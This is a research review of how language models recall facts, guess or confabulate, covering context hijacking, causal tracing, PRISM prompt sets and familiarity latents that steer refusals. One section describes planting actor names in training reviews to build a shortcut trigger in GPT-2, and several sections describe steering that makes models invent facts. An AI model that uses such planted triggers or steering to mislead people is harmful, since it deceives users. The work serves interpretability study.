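Niu and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible by training a program to switch off as few heads as possible while widening the gap between the scores of the right answer and the distracting one. The program selected 3% to 10% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the relation. For capital cities, it selected 36. In one prompt, a false statement that Germany's capital is Moscow preceded a question about the capital of Nigeria. The model still ranked the first piece of "Abuja" highest,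 but it ranked "Berlin" second and "Moscow" fourth. With the 36 heads off, "Berlin" fell to 53rd and "Moscow" to 68th. The model could still answer questions about other relations, which suggests that these heads are not the ones that retrieve facts in general. But the set of heads differed from one relation to the next, so switching off one fixed group would not remove the effect for every relation.

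Copying is only part of the problem. GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but answers "Chicago" if the prompt first states that the tower is not in Chicago, a true statement that should not change the answer. *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) calls this context hijacking and tests it in GPT-2, two versions of Gemma and LLaMA-2-7B on 21,919 prompts, each with a right answer and a chosen wrong one. Adding a sentence such as "Do not think of Guam", where Guam is the wrong answer, made the wrong answer more probable than the right one in many more cases, and repeating the sentence up to five times increased the number further. True sentences containing "not" had a similar effect in a test on twin cities. These counts overstate how often the models would give the chosen wrong answer, because it can become more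 probable than the right one while a third answer remains the most probable.

Related words also worked. "France" in the prompt could push a model towards the wrong answer "French", which copying a token cannot explain. Jiang and colleagues suggest that each word in the prompt acts as a clue to the answers associated with it. They prove that a one-layer transformer can retrieve answers this way, given enough clues. In their construction, attention weights all tokens equally, and the value matrix turns each token into support for the answers associated with it. In such a model, "Chicago" in the prompt would support the answer "Chicago" even if "not" came before it. In the invented scores for the Swedish botanist, the surrounding text would add a third column to those for the subject and the relation. Real models are less crude, and the version of Gemma trained to follow instructions did take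 some account of "not".

### Associations that compete

The cues so far can act together in one prompt, and Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, offer a common description of them. They define a subsequence as any set of tokens taken from the prompt in their original order, with gaps allowed. Its association with a piece of output is

Ψ = log [ P(output | subsequence in the prompt) / P(output) ]

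If "Elton John" appears in 0.1% of all outputs but in 2% of those whose prompts contain "Lion", "King" and "El", the ratio is 20 and Ψ is about 3. The example text describes a successful singer born in New York, and the answer begins with "El", so the correct continuation is Elvis Crespo. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely because John wrote songs for the film, even though he was not born in New York.

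If subsequences are independent, the log probability of an output is its baseline plus the sum of its associations with the subsequences in the prompt. The model gives a wrong answer when that answer's associations outweigh those of the right one. Independence is a strong assumption, since subsequences such as "Lion King" and "Lion" overlap. The explanation is also so general that almost any error can be made to fit it. Its usefulness depends on whether the subsequences that trigger an error can be found and traced to the training text.

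Sun and colleagues searched for the tokens that trigger an error by replacing tokens in hundreds of variants of a prompt and keeping the subsequence that best predicted the error. They then placed half of the prompt's tokens, chosen by this method, among other words. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters repeated the original error 46.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% when the tokens were chosen by attention weights, the best rival method. For Olmo-7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5% for the best rival. Olmo's training data is public, and triggers that appeared with an error more often in that data tended to reproduce it more often, with a correlation of 0.72. The tests covered biographies, invented software packages, false references and number problems, a wider range than short factual questions.

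The evidence so far does not establish that the model had the right fact available. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, using 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question names two scientists, gives a description that fits both, and adds a fact that rules one out. For example, a question might ask whether Einstein or Fermi is the physicist who did not formulate special relativity. The correct answer is Fermi, but the phrase "special relativity" is strongly associated with Einstein. The researchers also asked separately about the deciding fact for each scientist, to check whether the model had that fact available.

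| Model | Errors with less reasoning | Errors with more reasoning | Share of those errors where it knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.1% | 78% and 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 58% and 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 61% and 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 55% and 45% |

Without reasoning, DeepSeek was wrong on 34% of the questions for which it had stored both facts, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, there were no errors in six of the eight settings. Comparing the two people was therefore easy, and the difficulty was in using the right stored fact. Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rate may not be comparable with the others.

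All the models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so fame did not explain the errors. This seems to conflict with the popularity effects in comparisons and multiple-choice questions. Models probably know more about famous people, which could help them rule out the wrong person here. Hu and colleagues think the misleading associations are more specific, linking a person to an award, an institution or a field. They also saw models fail in similar ways on everyday choices, such as by advising someone to walk to a car wash because it is only 50 metres away. Their evidence is behavioural, and they could not measure how often any association appeared in the models' training data.

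In a follow-up, *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced the vectors of one keyword in a question about a scientist, such as an award, with an average vector that carries no particular meaning. This shifted the gap between the two candidates' scores (average log probability per token) by 0.45 when the model had been wrong and by 0.50 when it had been right, so strong associations accompany correct answers about as much as errors. However, two keywords pulled towards different candidates more often in the errors (19.3% of pairs) than in the correct answers (13.7%).

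Tong and colleagues also tested frequency as a cause by continuing to train Qwen2.5, Llama-3.2 and Ministral-3 models on 50 pairs of fictional people. For each pair, they varied how often a fact true of both people appeared with one rather than the other. The more often it appeared with one person, the more the models favoured that person when the fact came up later. The effect on their measure of preference grew from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral-3, but only from 0.002 to 0.06 in Llama-3.2. Because they controlled the frequency, this is better evidence of causation than the correlations in Olmo and GPT-J, though they trained only the last four layers.

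### Shortcut learning

Machine-learning researchers call the more general version of this problem shortcut learning. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right output in the training data without being part of the task. A model that relies on it does well on similar data but fails where the feature no longer predicts the right output. Answering "actor" to every question about an occupation relies on a shortcut, and so does guessing a person's language from their surname.

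When researchers create a shortcut themselves, they can follow it through the model. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to classify excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted one actor's name into some of the positive training reviews and another's into some of the negative ones. The names appeared in only about 0.3% of the roughly 25,000 training reviews. For the test, they put the same names into both positive and negative reviews.

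| Review | Name from positive reviews | Original name | Name from negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% correct | 84.1% correct | 54.3% correct |
| Negative | 33.4% correct | 69.9% correct | 87.4% correct |

The misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. When names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model relied on them almost completely.

Eshuijs and colleagues then replaced the planted name with a random one of the same length and copied the outputs of individual components from one run into the other. Three attention heads in late layers had most of the direct effect on the label, one of them far more than the others. These heads attended more to the planted name than to a random name, and the information they moved from it to the last position favoured one label. MLP layers, especially the first, had already added that information at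 the name's position. Models recall facts by a similar route, but here the attribute added to the name was "negative review".

The researchers describe this as a premature decision. The heads act in late layers, but the label information they use from the name's position cannot reflect any text after the name in the review.

Copying only the route through the first MLP layer and these heads reproduced 57% of the damage to positive reviews, so other components must also contribute. Switching off the heads that most strongly favoured a label cut the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy with the original names by less than one point. The test involved one kind of planted shortcut in a small model, and Eshuijs and colleagues caution that later heads can compensate for those switched off.

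## Can recall, heuristics and guessing be told apart inside a model?

Eshuijs and colleagues could trace their shortcut through GPT-2 because they had inserted it and knew which reviews contained it. With ordinary factual questions, nobody knows beforehand which answers a model recalls and which it guesses. Researchers have to sort the prompts by something observable from outside the model before they compare what happens inside it, so their findings depend on how accurate the sorting is. The most thorough attempt so far is PRISM, a procedure that Saynova and colleagues used to build separate sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B.

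### Correct answers that need no recall

Most tracing experiments select prompts only by whether the model completes them correctly. For GPT-2 XL, this leaves 1,209 prompts from CounterFact, the collection that Meng and colleagues built and many later studies reused. Saynova and colleagues found that heuristics could have produced the right answer in 510 of them, or 42%. The wording was enough in 335, a person's name in 155, and either one in 20. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "MacApp, a product created by" with "Apple", which is also a likely answer when the prompt names no product. It also gives Giuseppe Angeli's citizenship as Italian, which could be guessed from his name.

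Another 193 prompts are about subjects with so few Wikipedia page views that the model is unlikely to have memorised the fact. A further 28 appear to have no page-view score. The remaining 478 prompts, about 40% of the total, are plausible cases of recall, though some may be lucky guesses. CounterFact words each fact in only one way, so it can't be used to check whether the model gives the same answer when the prompt is reworded.

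The figure of 510 counts cases where the model could have used a heuristic, and it may still have recalled some of these facts. But a separate test suggests that the model does rely less on the subject when the filter flags a prompt's wording. When the researchers added noise to the subject, as in causal tracing, the right answer became more probable in 22 prompts, 18 of which the filter had flagged. Across all 1,209 prompts, noise tended to reduce the answer's probability by a smaller proportion when the filter had flagged the wording (a rank correlation of −0.41). One prompt about an athlete ends with "the sport of ice", which is enough to guess "hockey" whoever the athlete is.

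Selecting prompts by accuracy can also produce a different mixture for each model. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) examined other selections from CounterFact, with 10,000 prompts per model. The subject's name contained the right answer in 6,229 of the prompts for GPT-2 but only 2,855 of those for the larger Pythia-6.9B. The paper attributes this difference to the larger model's ability to recall harder facts, which means fewer of its correct answers come from easy prompts. None of the 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL had the answer in the subject's name.

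### How PRISM sorts prompts

PRISM uses seven relations: place of birth, place of death, citizenship, field of work, country of origin, place of founding, and capital of. Each relation has at least five wordings. They all stop just before the answer, and all but three, which are about fields of work, begin with the subject. For each prompt, the researchers record the three most probable next tokens, so an answer can qualify without being the most probable.

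An answer must first be of a valid type, such as a place for a birthplace, which rules out "The". Valid answers are then checked for stability across different wordings of the question. An answer counts as confident if it is among the top three for at least five wordings, and as a guess if it appears there for only one. Answers that appear for two, three or four wordings go into neither group.

Finally, three filters check for surface cues. The first flags an answer that overlaps with the subject's name. The second prompts the model for the city or country where the name is common, and flags the answer if it is among the ten most probable replies. The third replaces the subject with "he", "she" or a similar stand-in, as in "It is the capital city of", and flags the answer if it is among the top ten.

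| Set | Subjects | Requirements | Example from GPT-2 XL | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Real and fairly well known | Correct, confident, no filter flags it | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → Singapore | 1,322 |
| Heuristic answers | Invented | Confident, exactly one type of cue | "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of" → Canada | 8,352 |
| Guesswork | Real but obscure | Valid type, appears for one wording only | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → Russia | 3,282 |
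| Ordinary text | Taken from Wikipedia articles | The original next word is not a name or number | "Walker added an immense amount of material to the" → book | 1,000 |

The invented names matter because the filters can only show that a heuristic was available. If no such person exists, the model cannot have memorised a fact about them, so a confident answer must have come from something else. Saynova and colleagues took the names from an online generator and dropped any that matched a Wikidata entry.

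PRISM discards doubtful cases rather than classifying every answer. This keeps its sets clean, but it also means the recall set favours facts that can't be guessed from the name or the wording. "Sweden" for Astrid Lindgren, for example, would probably fail the name filter even if the model has memorized where she was born. For GPT-2 XL, only 191 facts passed, in several wordings each, compared with 580 and 601 for the Llama 2 models.

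A larger gap is that PRISM has no set of examples for the error Ghosal and colleagues describe, where the weights store the right answer but the model gives a generic one. All its heuristic answers are about people and things that don't exist, so it compares recall with what a model does when there is nothing to recall. A model that stores the fact but fails to use it might look different inside.

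### Causal tracing of each set

Saynova and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 prompts from each set. They divided each restored vector's effect by the probability that the noise had removed (the 54% in the Space Needle example), so that prompts with very probable answers would not dominate the average.

In GPT-2 XL, only exact recall showed a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. For ordinary text and guesswork, the late layers at the last position had the decisive effect. This late effect was much smaller for exact recall, and the researchers suggest that a large one may indicate that no recall took place. No site stood out for heuristic answers, although the subject's last token mattered more for them than for ordinary text. The two Llama 2 models gave broadly the same results.

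They then traced a mixture of 330 recall prompts, 340 heuristic ones and 330 guesses. The average again peaked at the subject's last token, as in Meng and colleagues' work, although two thirds of the prompts did not show that pattern on their own. For example, if restoring one vector recovers 30% of the lost probability in recall prompts and nothing in the others, the average for the mixture is about 10%. The peak stays in the same layer because the flat curves from the other prompts only lower it. Without the adjustment for probability, recall prompts influence the average even more, because their answers tend to be more probable.

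Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not prove the older results came from such a mixture. But it does show that a peak in an average is poor evidence of how a model answered any single prompt. The result also supports the account of recall itself, since the peak is clearest in the prompts most likely to involve recall.

The model's confidence may explain some of the contrast between the sets. The main results use the prompts whose answers had the highest probabilities. When the researchers repeated the analysis on the prompts whose answers had the lowest probabilities, the last position had larger effects. They think either their test for confident answers needs improvement or models process probable and improbable answers differently.

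### Blocking attention to the subject

Attention knockout separates the sets more clearly. In GPT-2 XL, the researchers blocked attention from the last position to either the subject or the other preceding tokens, nine layers at a time. The table gives the approximate largest drop in the answer's probability.

| Set | Subject blocked | Other tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15% |
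| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristic answers | almost none | 20% |
| Ordinary text | 7% | 50% |

Geva and colleagues' earlier figures (up to 60% for the subject and 35% to 45% for the other tokens) lie between the first two rows, roughly where a mix of recall and guesswork would fall. Saynova and colleagues draw the same conclusion. If so, true recall depends more on the subject, and less on the question's wording, than the earlier work implied.

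The 40% drop for guesswork shows that these answers depend partly on the subject. For example, Llama 2 7B guessed that Jean Trembley came from France, which the French-looking name could easily suggest. The right answer was Geneva. The procedure for collecting guesses does not apply the name filter, so the set probably includes answers that are based on how a name looks but change when the prompt is reworded. PRISM's guesses differ from its heuristic answers mainly in their stability and in whether the subject exists, and the same cue could influence both.

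The near-zero drop for heuristic answers combines two kinds of prompt, which an appendix separates. Surprisingly, blocking the subject clearly raised the probability of answers suggested by the wording, such as Canadian citizenship for "Balo Windhair". This makes sense if an unfamiliar name lends some support to other answers. In the invented scores for the Swedish botanist, too, "actor" does best when the subject contributes nothing.

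For answers suggested by the name, blocking the subject lowered the probability only slightly. Yet GPT-2 XL gives "Hirashima Hideyoshi" Japanese citizenship, which it could hardly do without using the name. The information that the name looks Japanese may reach the last position indirectly, through later words such as "citizenship", a route this knockout does not block. Saynova and colleagues leave the small effect unexplained and call for closer analysis. Their traces suggest that the name affects these answers, because the subject's last token mattered more, relative to the last position, than it did for answers suggested by the wording. A small drop under knockout is therefore weak evidence that a model ignored the name.

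The researchers also repeated Geva and colleagues' check for attention and MLP updates at the last position that rank the answer first. For exact recall, such updates were more common than in the earlier study. For heuristic answers, the MLP layers at the last position seem to produce the answer. For guesses, the updates seldom ranked the eventual answer first or even in the top three, but often ranked it in the top ten. The researchers suggest that late MLP layers then raise its probability, using information about both the relation and the subject. This fits Chughtai and colleagues' finding that MLP layers at the last position raise the scores of all answers that suit the relation.

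### Sorting single prompts

Averages can differ even when individual prompts overlap heavily. To see how well single prompts can be sorted, Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network, with one layer of 50 units, to identify which of the four sets a prompt came from. Its input was the tracing effect at every layer for the first and last tokens of the subject and the last token of the prompt. They trained it on 750 prompts from each set and tested it on 250 others. It identified the right set for 72% of prompts for GPT-2 XL, 78% for the smaller Llama 2 model and 74% for the larger one, compared with 25% for random choice.

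Ordinary text was the easiest to recognise. On the other three sets alone, which matter more for factual questions, the classifier labelled 67%, 73% and 70% of the prompts correctly. In GPT-2 XL it mislabelled 52 of the 250 recall prompts as heuristic answers, and in Llama 2 13B it mislabelled 49 of the 250 guesses as recall. When it labelled a prompt as recall, it was right 75% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. Recall prompts made up a quarter of the prompts here, and that rate would fall if they were rarer.

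Even these scores may overstate how well the method works. The recall set has well-known subjects, the guesswork set has obscure ones and the heuristic set has invented ones, so a classifier could do well by detecting how familiar a name is to the model rather than how the model reached its answer. Repetition may also inflate the scores. The 1,000 recall prompts for GPT-2 XL come from at most 191 facts, and the paper does not describe keeping all the wordings of a fact on one side of the split between training and test. The procedure is also slow, because it needs a separate restored run for each of the three tokens at each of the model's 48 layers.

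The filters also miss some cues. For invented subjects, GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 confident answers in which no filter found a cue. It connected "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer, and "Adolphe Trudeau" with Quebec. More than half of these answers were about capital cities, and PRISM has no filter that detects when a town's name looks typical of a country. Saynova and colleagues excluded these answers from the heuristic set, but similar ones could enter the recall set, which otherwise requires only that the subject be fairly popular and the answer correct. Popularity is only an indirect sign that the model has stored a particular fact.

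The prompts are in English and almost always put the subject first. In a question such as "Where was Astrid Lindgren born?", fewer words separate the name from the answer, so fewer later tokens can pick up information about the subject, which could change the knockout percentages considerably.

### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated PRISM on models from 2025 or 2026, and selecting prompts by accuracy remains common. Choe and colleagues, for example, used only CounterFact prompts that the model had answered correctly. The early attention they found in Qwen models may reflect a real difference in how those models recall facts. It could also arise partly because the Qwen models used heuristics to answer a different share of the prompts, which the study's design can't rule out.

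The same uncertainty affects work on speech. In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) traced facts in SpiritLM, a model built on Llama 2 that accepts both written and spoken prompts. They started with prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and kept those that SpiritLM also got right or nearly right. With written prompts, the traces closely resembled those of the original Llama 2 model. With spoken prompts, the effects at the subject were much weaker and more spread out. Modica and colleagues suggest that the speech training does not make full use of the recall mechanism learned from text, and also mention noise and imperfect matching of speech to text tokens. More guessing on spoken prompts would also weaken the effects at the subject.

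*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for a similar division in newer models. The researchers studied 12 models, including Llama-3-70B and Qwen3-32B, on four sets of questions. For each model they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal values and predicts whether its answer is wrong. When they blocked attention to the key words of the question, usually the subject and the property asked for, the probe's prediction flipped for one group of answers but not for the other. In the second group, the probe's output barely changed even when they removed the question and kept only the answer.

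Answers in the first group were more often correct and concerned more popular subjects, as expected if they involved recall. Luo and colleagues could also predict an answer's group from the model's internal values without blocking anything. In three of the models, the AUROC (the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other) ranged from 0.75 to 0.93. However, the experiment measures what the probe depends on, and a model may use the subject to produce an answer whose truth the probe can then estimate from the answer's text alone. The two groups therefore don't correspond directly to recall and guesswork, and the study doesn't separate heuristic answers from unstable guesses.

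PRISM's recall set also contains only correct answers, so it cannot show whether a model can answer wrongly despite a strong signal from the subject. Cheang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B can, with attention contributions from the subject as large for some wrong answers as for correct ones.

A similar division appears when models reproduce passages of their training text. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) studied three Pythia models, which continue some passages word for word when given the first 32 tokens. In many cases the rest is largely predictable, for instance because it repeats a pattern. The paper classes these passages as guessed and the remaining ones as recalled. A neural network of a type used for image recognition could tell guessed, recalled and non-memorised passages apart using only the attention weights. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed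 cases and false alarms, was at least 89% for every class. Guessed passages relied more on lower layers, and recalled ones on links between neighbouring words in upper layers. However, the paper defined guessing by the text itself, so the network may partly have detected visible features such as repetition. Continuing a passage word for word also does not require the model to identify a subject and look up one of its properties.

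Another approach tests more directly whether the model has the fact, without examining its internals. Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* counts a fact as stored if the model can reproduce it in a context like those where it would have appeared in training. It then checks whether the model can also answer a question about the fact directly, only after reasoning, or not at all. These checks yield five profiles, including one for facts that the model has stored but cannot recall. This profile is closer to the error Ghosal and colleagues describe than anything in PRISM. Tracing and knockout on such facts could show whether the subject's information fails to reach the last position or reaches it but is outweighed by a more common answer.

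## Does a model register whether it recognises the subject?

The classifier that Saynova and colleagues trained may have sorted prompts partly by how familiar each name was to the model. Models do carry a familiarity signal at the subject's last token, and in some chat models it influences whether the model answers or says that it doesn't know.

A model can recognise a name without having stored the fact needed to answer the question. For example, it may have seen a botanist's name many times but never her birthplace. Even a model that has stored the fact may not use it. Most experiments on recognition don't directly measure whether the model has stored the fact or whether it uses it.

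### Directions for known and unknown subjects

Much of this research relies on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites one of the model's vectors as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

The directions d and the offset b stay fixed, while the activations a depend on the input and are mostly zero. Researchers call each dictionary entry a latent or a feature, and many entries respond to something a person can name.

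Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for latents that respond to familiar or unfamiliar names. They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters to complete facts about nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers dropped the cases in between. For each latent they then computed, at the subject's last token,

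separation score = share of known subjects that activate it − share of unknown subjects that activate it

and the reverse difference for latents that respond to unknown subjects. A latent that is active for 80% of known players and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.7 for players. To find general latents, the researchers chose the ones whose lowest score across the four types of subject was highest. Scores increased up to about layer 9 and then levelled off.

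In Gemma 2 2B, the best "known" latent responds to the film title "12 Angry Men" and the best "unknown" latent to "20 Angry Men". Ferrando and colleagues also tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown latent was active for 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, so it misses many unfamiliar songs. The known latent was active for 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. Each latent's correlation with the probability of a name's tokens was below 0.07 in all three models, so neither simply tracks how predictable those tokens are.

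The labels "known" and "unknown" are rough. A model can guess a city's country from the look of its name, or a film's genre from its title, and two such correct guesses would get the subject labelled "known". Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge this problem and aimed only for a reasonable separation between the two groups.

They found the latents in the base model, before any training as a chat assistant, and then tested them in the chat version. Steering means adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the model's vectors as it runs:

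new x = x + αd

The researchers steered at the subject's last token and at the tokens that close the user's instruction, with α large enough to add about twice the length of the original vector. On 100 questions about unknown subjects, the unknown direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time. It also made the model decline to answer about a well-known basketball player. The known direction lowered refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to make up an answer to a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Without steering, the model had declined to answer that question. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the model could write along the unknown direction. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known direction did not reduce refusals at all.

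In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder separately extracted directions linked to inventing facts about unknown entities and used them to change how models behave, so the general result does not depend on one choice of latents.

### The effect on attention to the subject

Ferrando and colleagues identified two attention heads in Gemma 2 2B, in layers 18 and 20, that move the subject's attributes to the last position. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the layer 18 head promotes words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", and the layer 20 head promotes "NBA" and "basketball". From the last position, both heads attended more to the subject's last token when the subject was known.

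The known and unknown latents they steered with are in layers 13 and 15, early enough to affect these heads. They added each latent's direction to the vector at the subject's last token and measured attention in the later layers. Adding the unknown direction reduced attention to known subjects, and adding the known direction increased attention to unknown ones.

They suggest that the latents act through the subject's key. In the simplest case, leaving out normalisation and any layers in between, adding αd to the subject's vector changes the score that a query q gives it by

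change in score = α (q · dK) / √m

where K is the matrix that turns vectors into keys and m is the number of entries in a query. Attention weights depend exponentially on these scores, so a modest change can matter a lot. If the subject has an attention weight of 0.40 and its score falls by 1, its weight drops to about 0.20, and the other tokens share the difference.

The researchers tested whether the change was specific to these latents by comparing each one, on 100 prompts, with ten random latents from the same layer added at the same strength. The table shows how many of the ten comparisons gave a statistically significant difference in the expected direction.

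| Model | Known direction raised attention | Unknown direction lowered attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the second-best unknown latent did better (9 of 10 comparisons), so the failure there may be due to the choice of latent. The ten comparisons are not fully independent, because they all test the same direction against different alternatives. They also indicate only that an effect exists, not that it is large.

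This is direct evidence that changing the recognition signal can change attention to the subject, but it does not establish that the change in attention alters the answer. The experiment measured how much attention the subject received, not the vectors that the heads moved, and adding a direction to the subject's vector also changes what the heads can move. The refusals may not come from lost attention either, because in those experiments the researchers also added the direction at the end of the instruction, where it could reach the output without passing through the subject.

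### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic traced a more complete circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's chat models. They used features similar to the latents of a sparse autoencoder and tracked which features strengthened or suppressed others on particular prompts.

When asked which sport the unknown "Michael Batkin" plays, the model replies with an apology that it can't find a record of him. Features that respond to the chat format activate a group of "can't answer" features, which drive this reply. Refusal is therefore the default for any question in a chat. A second group of features, for unfamiliar names, also promotes refusal. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress both groups, and the model answers "Basketball". The word "sport" also raises the score of sports in general, much as relation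 heads do in Chughtai and colleagues' account.

Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport. Weakening them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words of uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had an interesting effect only when they pushed features well beyond their normal values, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

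It also explains one kind of confabulation. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it could not confidently name a paper. Karpathy's name had weakly activated several features for known entities and known answers, and these suppressed the refusal even though the model did not have the answer. When the experimenters weakened those features enough, the model refused.

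The wrong answer still depends on the subject, because the model named a famous paper in Karpathy's field and so used something it had stored about him. The misfire explains why the model answered at all, but other associations determined which paper it named. The evidence comes from a handful of prompts in one model, and the researchers selected those prompts because their method worked on them.

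A related steering experiment on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which has no default refusal, gives weaker support. Adding 4,697 features that are active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin to the Batkin prompt, at double strength, raises the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5% and puts it ahead of "golf". Many of those features may represent basketball itself, in which case the experiment inserts the answer as well as the recognition. Removing them from the Jordan prompt lowers the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, but removing the same number of random features lowers it by nearly as much.

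### Do models use the signal at its natural strength?

A model can react to steering along a direction it doesn't normally rely on, because a large push can set off computations that ordinary inputs never do. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the Gemma 2 2B latents with this possibility in mind.

In a reproduction of the original result, steering along the unknown direction raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown subjects. Changing the latent only at the subject's last token had less effect. Setting it near the top of its normal range raised abstention by just 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2), and setting it to the much higher value that the published steering reaches raised abstention by 12 points.

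A further test paired 148 questions about known subjects with similar ones about unknown subjects. The model abstained 27.7 points more often on the unknown ones. Copying the unknown latent's value from each unknown subject to its known partner reproduced 12% of that difference, and copying the known latent's value reproduced 5%. Neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. With so few pairs, the test could have missed a modest effect, but the latents don't account for most of the difference.

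The overall familiarity signal has more influence than these two latents. Che and Li also took the difference between the average vectors of known and unknown subjects and repeated the exchange along that direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, inserting the value from an unknown subject reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention, but removing it eliminated only 7%. In Gemma, inserting it reproduced 27% and removing it eliminated 61%. The Llama pattern would make sense if several parts of the model carry the same information and can make up for the loss of one.

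In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a recognition latent in Qwen3.6-27B that separated known from unknown subjects with an AUROC of 0.81, but steering with it did not make the model better at choosing when to refuse. Removing 200 latents at once raised the share of wrong answers about known subjects from 62% to 77% and lowered the share of right answers from 8% to zero. Because the model gave so few right answers to begin with, this drop is weak evidence about recall.

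Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, used a simple classifier on the internal values of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B to separate real from invented subjects perfectly. But the direction that best separated them was almost at right angles to the one that produced refusals. They also took a latent that responds to unfamiliar names and amplified it by up to 50 times, but refusals didn't change. That latent is in layer 22, after the two attribute-moving heads that Ferrando and colleagues studied, so the result isn't evidence against an effect on those heads. Many of the invented subjects also had names like "Norlandia", which a classifier could recognise as invented from their form.

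The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) computed a familiarity direction from the average difference between the model's activations for well-known athletes and for obscure or invented ones. Pushing the activations towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals on the well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing them the other way lowered refusals on the rest from 73% to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies. The first push added about 39% of the activation vector's length and the second about 13%, compared with roughly 200% in the original Gemma 2 experiments. However, Brzezinka applied the pushes at every position while the model wrote its answer, and tested them on the same athletes used to define the direction. The result shows that these pushes can strongly control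 refusal, but Brzezinka notes that it does not show that the model's own familiarity signal normally influences whether it refuses.

### Models that answer anyway

A familiarity signal can also exist in a model that never refuses. Brzezinka trained probes on twelve models to distinguish 1,200 real Polish people and places from 240 invented ones. In the largest model of each of the four families, the probes reached an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. A classifier that saw only the letters of the name reached 0.79, so spelling could account for part of this score. Three of these four models refused none of the time in 1,600 answers each. Only Gemma-4-12B refused, in 52% to 64% of its answers about real people and 3% of those about real cities. A general caution about biographies may explain this difference better than familiarity alone.

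Small models also differ in whether they answer or refuse by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 30% to 32% correctly, but they differed greatly in how often they refused. Among questions about events after the training data ended, Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of those it did not answer correctly, while Qwen3-1.7B refused only about a third. All of Qwen's refusals were on such questions, which nearly always mention a year. Kazei concludes that Qwen attempts an answer by default and refuses only when a cue such as a recent date prompts it to, the reverse of Claude 3.5 Haiku. A search through 32,768 features found none that marked a confabulation, which fits the idea that the model answers as usual without the fact it needs. The search covered only one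 dictionary at one layer, so it may have missed such a feature.

Kazei also tested what the refusal direction controls. When Kazei pushed Qwen towards refusal on questions it had answered wrongly, 97% of its replies began like a refusal, but only 30% ended as one. In the rest, the model began with a phrase such as "As of" and then gave an answer. Making the model start with those words, without changing its internal values, had about the same result. Pushing Qwen away from refusal turned 77% of its refusals into wrong answers, while 93% of its correct answers stayed correct. The direction controls how the reply begins, and removing the refusal does not uncover a stored fact.

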